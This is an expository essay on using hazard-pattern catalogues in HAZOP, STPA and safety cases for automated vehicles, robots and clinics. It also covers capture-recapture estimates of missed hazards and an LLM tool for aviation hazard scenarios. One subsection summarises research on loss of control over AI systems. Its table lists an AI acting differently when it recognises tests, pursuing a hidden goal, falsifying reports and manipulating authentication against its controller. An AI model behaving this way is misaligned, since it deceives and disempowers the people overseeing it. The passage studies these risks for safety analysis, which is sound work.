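Default values are assumptions too. The manufacturer of the cheaper drone in Hunter and colleagues' example gives no wind limit in the manual and tells owners not to fly in "adverse weather conditions such as rain, snow, fog, and wind". Hunter and colleagues chose a default limit of 3 metres per second because zero seemed unrealistic for flying outdoors. In gusts of 2 metres per second, the wind check would therefore allow a flight that the manufacturer advises against. The default may well be reasonable, but a test flight would be better evidence. Until someone does one, the safety case should mark the limit as assumed. Hunter and colleagues suggest showing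 pilots which values are defaults.

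## Where catalogues enter hazard analysis and safety cases

Most teams that build automated vehicles start with an established method, usually HAZOP or STPA, so a catalogue of hazard patterns helps them only if it fits into one of the method's steps. They also have to persuade a regulator or a customer that the analysis found the hazards that matter. They may want to cite the catalogue as evidence of this, but it can be weak evidence even if it is a good source of ideas.

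### HAZOP

In a HAZOP of an automated vehicle, the team works through four steps:

1. List the vehicle's functions and the situations in which it will operate.
2. Apply each guide word to each function to produce a list of possible malfunctions.
3. Work out what the vehicle would do in each situation if the malfunction occurred.
4. Record the malfunctions that could hurt someone, and the hazard that each one leads to.

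A catalogue can help a team choose its guide words before the analysis starts. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins describes a set from 2016 with separate words for perception, planning and action, such as "non-existent" for perception and "conflicting" for planning. Hawkins notes that analysts have little guidance on how to adapt guide words to automated driving. Molloy and McDermid tried to provide that guidance for perception.

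In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) studied a system that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. They applied seven guide words to each of 24 functions, giving 168 combinations to consider. NHTSA published these results in the study's appendices.

| Function | Malfunction | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on when the driver asks | The system does not switch on | Not hazardous |
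| Switch on when the driver asks | The system switches on without the driver's knowledge | Improper handover to the driver |
| Switch off when the driver asks | The system does not switch off | Improper handover to the driver |
| Alert the driver when the system switches off or has a fault | There is no alert | Improper handover, or too much or too little steering |
| Alert the driver when the system switches off or has a fault | The alert stays on permanently | Not hazardous |

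A catalogue can also help in the third step, when the team judges the consequences. A failure to switch on is harmless if the driver notices it. But if the driver presses the button, assumes the system is on and lets go of the wheel, nobody is steering the car. If the car is 0.9 metres from the lane marking and drifts towards it at 0.3 metres per second, it reaches the marking in three seconds.

The guide word "loss of function" leads the team to this malfunction, but not to the question of what the driver believes. The mode-change pattern covers this because it includes the question of how the operator learns of the mode. That question also casts doubt on the entry about the permanent alert, because a driver who always sees the alert will not notice when the system actually switches off.

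### STPA

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks at how people and machines control a system. Its developer, Leveson, argues that accidents happen when this control fails to keep the system within safe limits, even if every part is working. As Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, explain, the method has four steps:

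1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. Examine each control action, such as a command to steer, for four ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out the scenarios that could cause each unsafe control action.

The four kinds of unsafe control action apply to the lane-centring system's steering as follows.

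| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The car drifts towards the edge of the lane and the system does not steer |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The system follows old lane markings and steers the car into roadworks |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system stops steering and only then alerts the driver |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The system stops steering halfway round a bend |

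The four kinds are as general as guide words, and a catalogue adds little to them. It is more useful in the fourth step, the search for causes. If the system stops steering halfway round a bend, the third step identifies the danger but doesn't suggest a cause. Hawkins calls the search for causes the most challenging part of STPA because it relies so heavily on the engineers' knowledge and experience.

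Becker and colleagues used a list of generic causes for this step. The list covers hardware in great detail. It has eight kinds of external disturbance under the electronic controller alone, from vibration to "organic growth", and most of them appear again under the sensors, the actuators and the wiring. The entry for an incorrect "process model", the controller's internal picture of what it controls, has only two subheadings, and the entry for "conflicting control action" has none.

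Hazard patterns can supply the missing detail. The scenarios in this table are invented, but each could explain why the system stopped steering in the bend.

| Entry in the list | Pattern | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Process model incomplete or incorrect | Mode change | The driver rests a hand on the wheel, and the software concludes that the driver has taken over |
| Process model incomplete or incorrect | Outdated information | An old map shows the bend as outside the roads on which the system may operate |
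| Incorrect wiring connection | Mistaken identity | A mechanic has swapped the wires of two buttons, so a driver who tries to change the cruising speed switches off the steering |
| Power supply faulty | Start-up | The power fails for a moment and the controller restarts with steering switched off |
| Conflicting control action | Conflict | The stability control brakes one wheel, and the lane-centring system gives way to it |

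Each scenario needs a different remedy. A better hand sensor would prevent the first but not the swapped wires. However, the patterns add work to an already long analysis. Becker and colleagues' STPA produced more than 1,000 causes, so a team that adds patterns also needs a way to decide which scenarios to study closely.

Hawkins also points out that STPA has no systematic way to relate a controller's state to its control actions. He suggests that analysts could add state machines, though few do. This gap matters most for mode hazards, and Rushby's comparison of two state machines would help fill it. The team could reserve that comparison for controllers whose mode a person has to know.

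### Systems that change their own behaviour

Some teams have extended STPA's list of causes for particular kinds of system. Diemert and Weber did this for self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or structure while running. In these, a managed system does the work, and a managing system monitors it, decides whether to change it and carries out the change. Diemert and Weber found that most earlier methods covered hazards only in the managed system and were based on the assumption that the managing system would make every change correctly.

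Adaptations can be sorted into four types, each with its own list of causes to consider. In the table, the warehouse robot adapts its speed limit to the floor. It must be able to stop within 3 metres.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Some causes to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change does not affect safety functions | The robot changes how often it uploads its logs | The monitoring software takes processing time that the braking function needs |
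| I | The system chooses among options that are safe in all conditions | The limit is 1 or 1.5 metres per second | The system applies an option from outside the approved set, or a fault corrupts the stored set |
| II | The system chooses among fixed options, some of which are safe only in certain conditions | The limit can also be 2 metres per second, but only on a dry floor | The system's record of the conditions is late, wrong or missing |
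| III | The system may create new options, and must check their safety while running | The robot calculates a new limit for each floor | The system's goals conflict, or a fail-safe setting comes too late |

The speeds follow from the earlier stopping-distance formula. On a wet floor, where the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.75 + 2.25 = 3 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second and 5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If the robot drives from a dry floor onto a wet one at 2 metres per second and takes five seconds to update its record, it travels 10 metres too fast to stop in time.

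Standard STPA already covers a controller that acts on a wrong process model. Diemert and Weber add more specific places to look for the error: the record of the surroundings, the record of the system's own settings, the adaptation goals, or the set of approved options. Their underwater vehicle scenario shows how such causes combine. One of the vehicle's sensors slows down, and the managing system correctly receives this information. But the managing system's stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it chooses a speed too high for the sensor, and the vehicle records inaccurate data.

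Diemert and Weber also applied the method to a water heater and a wireless sensor network. They showed in the three analyses that the list is usable, but did not test whether it works better than ordinary STPA.

The list concentrates on the system itself and doesn't cover what people expect of it. An adaptation is an indirect mode change, because the system changes without a command from the operator. A worker who has seen the robot stop in 3 metres all morning may step out 4 metres in front of it after it moves onto a wet floor. An analyst who also used the mode-change pattern would ask who relies on the old behaviour.

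### Loss of control of AI systems

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists causes of loss of control over AI systems, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system. In the paper's control structure, people are the controller and the AI is part of the process they control. The table of causes is intended to provide "guidewords" for STPA's fourth step, and it runs from effects to causes, an order that STPA's developers recommend.

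| Part of the control structure | Standard cause | Example of an addition for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's rules for acting | The rules are inadequate | The organisation depends on the AI too much to switch it off |
| The controller's process model | The model is wrong | The AI behaved well in tests because it recognised that they were tests |
| The controlled process | It does not carry out a command | The AI has a different goal and obeys only commands that do not interfere with it |
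| The sensor | Feedback is wrong or missing | The AI gives false information about what it is doing |
| The actuator | The command has no effect | The AI manipulates the authentication check and treats the real controller as an impostor |

The main addition is the possibility that the controlled process works against the controller. Adding a second sensor, a common remedy for an unreliable one, may not help if the AI can influence both readings. The team needs a source of information that the AI cannot influence, which is a different requirement from accuracy. The entry on authentication also describes an identity hazard, an unusual one because the system deliberately misidentifies the person giving the command.

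Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI reads chat messages and flags possible bomb plots. Staff check samples of the conversations that it flags and of those that it doesn't. Suppose it has failed to flag five plots among 100,000 conversations, and the staff read 1,000 of these at random. The chance that they read at least one of the five is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05.

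The check will probably miss the problem even if the AI isn't hiding anything. The agency also compares the AI's flags with information about threats from other sources. That comparison doesn't depend on which conversations the staff happen to read.

Barrett and colleagues call their table preliminary. It covers one simple control structure during normal operation and leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that modify their own training. They found it straightforward to apply, but they had written both the table and the example they applied it to. Some entries are too broad to be useful prompts. The column for characteristics of AI includes "breadth and depth of knowledge" and "human error", neither of which helps an analyst decide what to check in a particular system.

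### What guidance and standards require

The most detailed published requirements on hazardous scenarios come from the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). The university first issued the guidance in 2022. The new version, 1.1, mainly changes the material on verification, so the approach to hazards is largely the same.

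SACE describes a hazardous scenario as a combination of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. In one example, a robot is following a planned path, a stationary object is in the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. To find such scenarios, the analyst takes each decision and considers what is really there, what the system believes is there and what the system could do. An extract from SACE's analysis of the robot follows.

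| Is there an object in the path? | Does the robot believe there is? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Change path | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

The robot has four options, so there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, although some are impossible. The analyst also has to consider false beliefs that make the system too cautious. In another of SACE's examples, a car at a roundabout stops for a cyclist who isn't there, and the car behind could run into it.

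An analyst who asks only yes-or-no questions about an object can miss an identity hazard. Suppose two workers are in the robot's path and it has merged them into one track. An object is in the path and the robot has detected one, so the table shows no disagreement. If the robot then changes path to avoid the worker it is tracking, the table lists the action as "safe", though the robot may hit the other worker. An analyst using the identity pattern would also ask how many objects there are and whether the robot tracks each one separately.

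SACE treats the system's belief as a possible cause and leaves it out of the hazardous scenario. A team that takes "the robot merges two workers" from a catalogue must therefore record it as a cause and write a scenario describing what the robot does as a result.

The guidance states that hazardous scenarios "shall be validated", partly to check that the team has identified all of them. It suggests an independent review or further analysis, such as simulation. As the design becomes more detailed, the team must also look for failures that the design could introduce. The team must justify its method and any changes it has made to an existing one. A team that adds its own patterns to a HAZOP would therefore have to explain why they suit the system.

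For this later analysis, SACE suggests two additional guide words, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The second would cover the coordinates that the GPS receiver displayed near Kandahar, if the newspaper accounts are correct. SACE also requires an analysis of what happens when a system leaves the conditions it was designed for. For example, an agricultural robot that can work in rain but not in snow may not detect when sleet becomes snow. Even if it does, it may have nobody to hand control to, which is one of the problems that the mode-change pattern covers.

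UL 4600, a standard that requires developers of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case, is closer to a catalogue. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the most recent in June 2026. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause contains a requirement followed by "prompt elements", which are meant to keep developers from missing something important. The article quotes Nat Beuse, the head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit: "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

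UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and its lists of prompts as "non-exhaustive", and expects developers to add items of their own. Two limits on the standard's scope affect how a team can use the lists:

- The standard covers whether a vehicle correctly carries out a change of control, but not whether a human driver is ready to take over. Much of the mode-change pattern falls outside it, including most of what went wrong in San Antonio.
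- The prompts are mainly about road vehicles. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), notes that many also apply to other ground vehicles but does not separate these from the rest. The third edition added trucks. A team with a warehouse robot would have to sort the prompts itself.

Two ISO standards divide road-vehicle hazards by cause. Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs* explains that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, while safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448, deals with functions that are inadequate even when they work as designed. A lane-centring system malfunctions if it can't find the lane because its camera has lost power. If the camera works but the software can't make out worn markings, the intended function is insufficient.

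A HAZOP entry such as "does not detect the lane markings" can describe either a malfunction or a limitation of a system working as designed, so the team has to separate the causes before it can apply the relevant standards. A team that looked only for malfunctions would have little reason to consider a tracker that swaps the identities of two people, because this can happen when no component has failed.

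ISO 26262 suggests finding hazards through brainstorming, checklists, a study of component failures and field studies. Hawkins writes that none of these has proved particularly effective for automated driving, mainly because there are so many situations to consider. A catalogue that is only a checklist would have the same weakness. Users need to combine each entry with the vehicle's operating situations, as in a HAZOP.

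### A catalogue as evidence in a safety case

When a team uses a catalogue as a prompt, a poor entry wastes only a few minutes of discussion, and a missing entry does no harm if somebody thinks of the hazard anyway. When the team cites the catalogue as evidence that it found the relevant hazards, readers of the safety case may rely on it without repeating the analysis, so a missing entry can give them false confidence.

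*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021), from the consultancy Adelard, includes a template for arguing that a hazard analysis is complete and valid. The template has six claims, each with suggested evidence.

| Claim | Examples of suggested evidence |
|---|---|
| The criteria for judging risk are adequate | Approved tables that combine likelihood and severity |
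| The process is appropriate | Verified checklists, the track record of methods such as HAZOP and STPA |
| The analysts are competent | Qualifications, experience and training |
| The analysis identifies all relevant scenarios | Minutes of reviews, simulations, incident reports, analysis of the operational design domain |
| The analysis identifies all credible causes | Minutes of reviews, simulations, incident reports, analysis of causes and consequences |
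| The analysis identifies all potential controls | Simulations, performance in service, reviews of which controls are practical |

The template lists "verified checklists" only as evidence that the process is appropriate, not under the claims about scenarios and causes. A completed catalogue can therefore show that the team searched sensibly, but the team needs other evidence that the search found what it should have.

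The fire service's analyst, for example, could answer all 47 prompts about mode changes and still miss the problem with the throttle stick. Because every prompt would have an answer on record, a reader could easily assume that the analyst had found every hazard.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a team look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. The throttle stick is a rebutting defeater for the claim that the fire service found every relevant scenario. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim. For example, if the catalogue was written for drones with one pilot each, a complete set of answers is weak evidence about one operator with two drones, even if nobody can name a hazard that the analysis missed.

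To use a catalogue as evidence, a team would therefore have to answer several further questions:

- **Does the catalogue fit the system?** Bloomfield and colleagues warn that checklists and experience from earlier systems may need adaptation. A vehicle without an operator may expose fewer people to physical hazards such as slips, but it also has nobody on board to correct a mistake.
- **Who checked the catalogue?** The safety case should give the version and explain which accidents and systems the entries came from.
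- **Who applied it, and to what?** The template calls for a broad range of expertise, including end users and specialists in the type of machine learning involved. The team also has to show that its description of the system was complete enough for the questions to work.
- **Has anything changed since?** Hazards can vary with the place of use, so the template recommends a review before the system moves to a new environment.
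- **What else did the team use to look for hazards?** The template suggests simulations and a wide range of reviewers when completeness is hard to justify.

The last question is partly about independence. If a reviewer checks the analysis with the catalogue the team used to produce it, the reviewer and the team are likely to miss the same hazards. The package router's error message had the same weakness. A reviewer could instead use a different catalogue, or start from incident reports and check whether the analysis covers each incident.

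The appendices to Becker and colleagues' NHTSA study sort 12 complaints from car owners about lane-keeping and lane-centring systems by STPA's types of unsafe control action. The largest group concerned systems that were unavailable or did not intervene when needed. Twelve complaints are too few to test an analysis, and owners often don't know what caused a problem. But a team that sorts incidents and hazards into the same categories can see which incidents it failed to anticipate in its analysis. If an incident fits none of the categories, the catalogue may need a new entry.

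## Whether catalogues make hazard analysis more complete

A hazard analysis is complete if it has found every hazard that matters. Nobody has a full list of a real system's hazards to compare it with, so the claim that a catalogue helps rests partly on an argument. The argument has five premises:

- Failures recur in classes.
- Most of a new system's hazards belong to classes that engineers already know.
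- Analysts can recognise which classes fit their system.
- The catalogue's questions reveal hazards that analysts would otherwise miss.
- The extra hazards are worth the time it takes to find them.

Even if all five are true, a catalogue only makes an analysis more complete. Some hazards will still be missing.

### Old classes and new systems

The best evidence that failures recur in classes is that the same kinds appear in unrelated industries. People have mistaken the mode of a text editor, an airliner's autopilot and a destroyer's steering, and a British fire alarm standard guarded against silent failure before the 2003 blackout. A sceptic could reply that anyone who looks for similarities between accidents will find some, and that many accidents fit several classes.

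Overlapping classes do little harm while a team is searching for hazards. If two patterns lead to the same hazard, the team writes it down twice and deletes one entry. Overlap causes more trouble when someone tries to measure coverage. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared the risks that two teams had found at a London clinic. Two of the researchers independently judged which risks on the two lists matched, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A claim that a catalogue covers 90% of known hazards would therefore depend a good deal on who sorted the hazards.

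Work on driverless vehicles gives some support to the idea that new systems mostly have old kinds of hazard. Bagschik and colleagues listed 37 possible malfunctions of an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder. In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) found that all 37 fitted six deviations, in which the vehicle either fails to accelerate, brake or change direction when it should, or does one of these things when it shouldn't.

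That result is less impressive than it sounds, because those six deviations cover almost any movement a vehicle can make. A car that misjudges a bend and a car that swerves around an imaginary pedestrian both "change direction improperly". A new hazard is more likely to fit a broader class, but an analyst learns less from the match.

A stronger objection is that new hazards often come from interactions between parts that each work as designed. The lane-centring system in the NHTSA study had 24 functions, which makes 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. A catalogue can prompt an analyst to ask whether two functions might command the same equipment, but it can't show which of the 276 pairs to worry about.

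A defender of catalogues can answer that most new interactions are new instances of old classes. When the fire service gave its drones separate return heights, drone A had to climb through drone B's search height. This hazard was new, but the mover and obstacle pattern describes it well. The answer fails if the class is missing from the catalogue. Barrett and colleagues had to extend STPA's list of causes to cover an AI system that works against the people controlling it, and a team using the older list would have had no prompt to consider that cause.

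### Recognising a match

Analysts can apply a pattern only to the parts of a system they have in front of them. This limit mattered at the London clinic, which monitored patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Potts and colleagues had two teams analyse the clinic's risks on the same day, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer.

One team used SWIFT, a structured form of brainstorming in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions about each step. The other used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each step could fail and rates the consequences. The SWIFT team found 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA team found 72 in six hours. Fewer than half of the risks on each list had even a partial match on the other. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA team rated most serious had a full match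 on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk that staff would record the wrong dose.

Some risks were missing from both lists. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but it barely came up in either workshop. Both teams worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only the steps the clinic controlled. Neither team mentioned needle safety or the possibility of the clinic's electronic record disagreeing with the paper record each patient carries. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the topic aside because it didn't fit the method.

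A catalogue could help a little here, because a pattern's roles prompt analysts to look for things that their description omits. Someone using the pattern for outdated information would have to ask who else keeps a copy of the record, which might lead them to the patient's paper copy. But a pattern can't cover every detail, as the drone's throttle stick showed. Potts and colleagues suggest that teams record issues that seem out of scope and regularly review whether the scope should change.

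### Do the prompts find more hazards?

Diemert and Weber describe the most direct test of a method, which is to compare the causes it identified with the problems people report over the system's lifetime. Researchers more often compare one method with another, because that doesn't require waiting years for the result.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, came closer to the direct test. Two hospital teams had used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. The researchers then checked the results against 22 incidents that staff at the same hospitals had reported over three years. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of the incidents (59%). They had missed seven omitted doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

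"Omission" is among the most basic guide words. If the teams had applied it to the step in which a nurse gives the drug, they would very likely have listed omitted doses, and their coverage would have risen from 13 incidents to 20. This is good evidence that a short list of prompts can help teams find many hazards they would otherwise miss. But the estimate was made in hindsight, and nobody gave the teams the guide word to see whether they would use it.

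*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compares whole methods instead. The researchers divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. The methods were FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The researchers then counted the software safety requirements each group produced.

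| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The differences in the first column were statistically significant. STPA also has the most built-in prompts, such as its four kinds of unsafe control action, so the result is consistent with prompts being helpful. But the methods differ in many other ways, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

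The measurements have problems too. The first column gives each method's share of the requirements the groups reported, because nobody knew the true number. These shares add up to 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the total counts shared ones more than once. The classification of requirement types came partly from Leveson, who developed STPA, so it may have favoured her method. Although 21 people took part, each method produced only three group reports.

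Experiments on checklists test the question more directly, because they keep the task the same and change only the prompts. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), some reviewers searched code for defects with a checklist and others searched however they liked. The two groups did not differ significantly in the defects they found, the effort they spent or the false alarms they raised, though the reviewers without a checklist found slightly more defects on average. The study also cites two earlier experiments on written software requirements, by Porter and Votta and by Lanubile and Visaggio, in which checklists made no difference to the number of defects found.

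These results give reason to doubt that a checklist always helps. They may also combine two opposite effects, because a checklist can help readers find the kinds of defect it lists while drawing their attention away from other kinds. Suppose a document contains ten defects of listed kinds and ten of unlisted kinds. Readers with the checklist might find eight listed defects and two unlisted ones, while readers without it find five of each. Both groups find ten, but the checklist users miss eight unlisted defects instead of five. In a hazard analysis, the eight they miss could include a fatal hazard.

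A team can reduce this risk by searching freely before it opens the catalogue. A catalogue that leaves substantial thinking to the user also helps. Bloomfield and colleagues designed their templates to support the user's own thinking, unlike a standard form for a will, which needs only a few details. Still, checklist experiments are only indirect evidence about hazard patterns, because searching code for mistakes is a different task from imagining accidents.

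Nobody appears to have compared the same hazard analysis with and without a catalogue of hazard patterns. The closest experiment is probably one from 2006 by Törner, Johannessen and Öhman, which Graubohm and colleagues cite. In that experiment, on an electronic steering lock, applying generic failure modes to the whole system was more efficient than applying a list of generic low-level hazards to its components. This favours one kind of generic list over another, but doesn't show that either is better than using no list.

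Research on patterns that describe solutions has the same gap, although engineers have used these patterns for much longer than anything called a hazard pattern. Gleirscher and Kugele surveyed two decades of work on safety designs and safety arguments and reported a lack of research on how patterns improve claims about a system's safety.

Security researchers have shown that catalogues can be tested in experiments. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* describes an experiment with air traffic management professionals, and *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2015) describes one with 18 master's students. Both compared catalogues written for a particular field with general ones. A test of hazard patterns could make the same comparison and add a group with no catalogue. Hazard analysis is done in teams, so the test would need many participants. Eighteen people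 in teams of three would produce only six results, two for each of the three groups.

### Too many candidates

Systematic methods can produce more candidate hazards than anyone can review. Bagschik and colleagues generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios from their 37 malfunctions, even though their vehicle had a very limited job. Automatic filtering left 750 to assess by hand. At ten minutes each, those would take 125 hours, compared with 3,500 hours for the full set.

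Graubohm and colleagues cut the number by starting from the vehicle's movement instead of its malfunctions. In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction and waits in the middle of the road for the car to pass. They considered five deviations, such as braking too sharply, and found five hazardous scenarios, three for the pedestrian and two for the passengers.

Despite this saving, an analyst who starts from the movement still has to work out later which malfunctions could cause it. At least nine kinds of malfunction, from poor lane detection to a defective wheel, can make a car change direction improperly. The number of traffic situations also remains a problem, because even a single type of road has too many to review by hand.

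Patterns fall somewhere between these two approaches. The fire service's 47 prompts on mode changes would take about four hours at five minutes each, which is worthwhile if they reveal even one way for a drone to hit the boat crew. Applying a catalogue of 50 patterns to every pair of functions would take much longer, so a team would need to choose its patterns by the structure of the system and spend the most time on those with the worst outcomes.

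A slower method can also be more productive per hour. In the students' experiment, STPA took 28 minutes longer than fault tree analysis, but dividing the average shares by the average times gives 23% of the reported requirements per hour for STPA and 16% for fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner suggest that the students' inexperience contributed to the time STPA took.

### Estimating what remains

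A team may be able to estimate how many hazards it has missed even if it can't list them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for hazards if two teams analyse the same system separately.

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards, its 15 must be half of 30. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards with m in common, the estimated total is

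N = n₁n₂/m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, so about 5 remain.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of matches. If only eight hazards had matched, the total would be 37.5 and the number remaining would be 10.5, more than twice as many. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that software teams use the method to decide whether to stop inspecting a document, but need at least four inspectors for suitable results.

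The calculation also assumes that the two teams' lists are independent, meaning that a hazard on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. A shared catalogue breaks this assumption by making the same hazards easy for both teams to find. Suppose a system has 50 hazards and the catalogue's questions point to 25 of them. Each team finds 80% of those 25 and 20% of the others.

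| | In the catalogue | Not in the catalogue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of hazards | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Found by each team | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Found by both teams | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Found by at least one team | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Still missing | 1 | 16 | 17 |

The estimated total is 25 × 25 / 17, or about 37. The teams have found 33, so they would conclude that about 4 hazards remain, when the true number is 17. The catalogue doesn't cover 16 of those 17. If the teams found nothing outside the catalogue, they would be estimating how many hazards the catalogue covers instead of how many the system has.

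The error always goes in this direction when the same hazards are easy for both teams. Let pᵢ be the probability that each team finds hazard i. The expected length of each list is the sum of the pᵢ, and the expected overlap is the sum of their squares, so with large numbers the estimate is close to

(Σpᵢ)² / Σpᵢ².

This estimate cannot exceed the true number of hazards, and it equals that number only if every hazard is equally easy to find. Some hazards are more obvious than others even without a catalogue. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives the same warning about two inspectors looking for product defects.

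Even mild dependence between samples can make a search look more complete than it is. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives an example with three samples, in which the second catches 60% of the individuals the first caught and 50% of the rest. The three samples together catch 87.5% of the population, but a calculation that treats the first two as independent gives 95.4%. In a system with 1,000 hazards, the analysts would think they had missed about 42 when they had missed 125.

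Teams can also depart from independence in the other direction. If one team uses only mode patterns and the other only identity patterns, their lists will hardly overlap. If they listed 20 and 15 hazards with 2 in common, the estimate would be 150. *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) describes a real case, an attempt to count children seriously injured in road accidents in Northumbria. Police and hospital records had very few children in common, so the standard estimate was far too high.

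A team may not know whether its estimate is too high or too low. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) notes that unknown dependence causes errors of unknown size and direction. It cites a study by Schouten and colleagues, who concluded, partly for this reason, that capture-recapture may be unsuitable for routine checks on whether cancer registers are complete.

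Potts and colleagues applied the method to the clinic, counting each partial match as half a match, and estimated a total of 190 risks. The teams had found about 110 different ones, which left about 80 unfound. The same formula gives a total of about 260 if only full matches count, and about 150 if partial matches count in full. The shared task diagram probably made the estimate too low, while the use of two different methods may have made it too high. Even by the lowest estimate, the teams missed about 45 risks, and the earlier investigations had already identified some that both teams missed.

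Two teams that share a catalogue therefore shouldn't put a reassuring estimate in a safety case. Having one team work without the catalogue would remove that source of dependence, but the teams would still need separate descriptions of the system. Otherwise, both could miss whatever a shared description leaves out.

### Language models that write hazard scenarios

Language models can now produce candidate hazards much faster than a team can. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) tests HaGen, a tool that draws on a NASA database of voluntary, confidential incident reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff.

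In HaGen, the analyst chooses an outcome, such as an emergency landing. The model receives a list of fields, such as weather, phase of flight and human factors, with the values each can take. It fills in the fields and writes a short account of how those factors led to the outcome. HaGen also shows the analyst the most similar real reports and a score for how plausible the combination is.

The score depends on precedent. For a scenario with p causes, it is

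δ₁/C(p, 1) + δ₂/C(p, 2) + … + δₚ/C(p, p),

where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the causes and δₖ is how many of those combinations have occurred with the same outcome at least once. Suppose a scenario blames an emergency landing on icing and a communication breakdown. If each has led to an emergency landing before, but never together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1 out of a possible 2.

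The researchers set aside 1,993 of 9,964 reports for testing. They tried three small language models, with and without extra training on past reports, and with either zero or three examples in the prompt. Each of the 12 setups generated 20 scenarios for each of 10 outcomes. An output counted as invalid if it broke the required format, used a value that wasn't allowed or described the wrong outcome.

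The setup the researchers judged best used Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, with three examples and no extra training, and 13% of its outputs were invalid. Without examples, the same model's invalid outputs fell to 4%, but its outputs resembled real incidents much less. Extra training usually made the results worse, and in two setups it left at least 97% of outputs invalid.

To judge realism, the researchers compared each scenario with the most similar report in the test set. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if two sets of factors are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The best setup averaged 0.54, which was better than random combinations but about the same as older programs that generate the factors without a language model.

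A second version, HaGen+, therefore uses one of those older programs to select the factors. The program repeatedly varies combinations of causes and keeps those with high plausibility scores. The language model writes only the account. This change removed the invalid outputs and made the quality more consistent.

No expert rated the scenarios, and nobody tested whether analysts who used the tool found more hazards. Similarity to past reports is a poor measure of a new scenario's value, because a scenario unlike anything in the database could still happen. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the reports are biased towards events that people noticed and survived. The three models are also much weaker than the best available in 2026, so newer models might do better on the same test.

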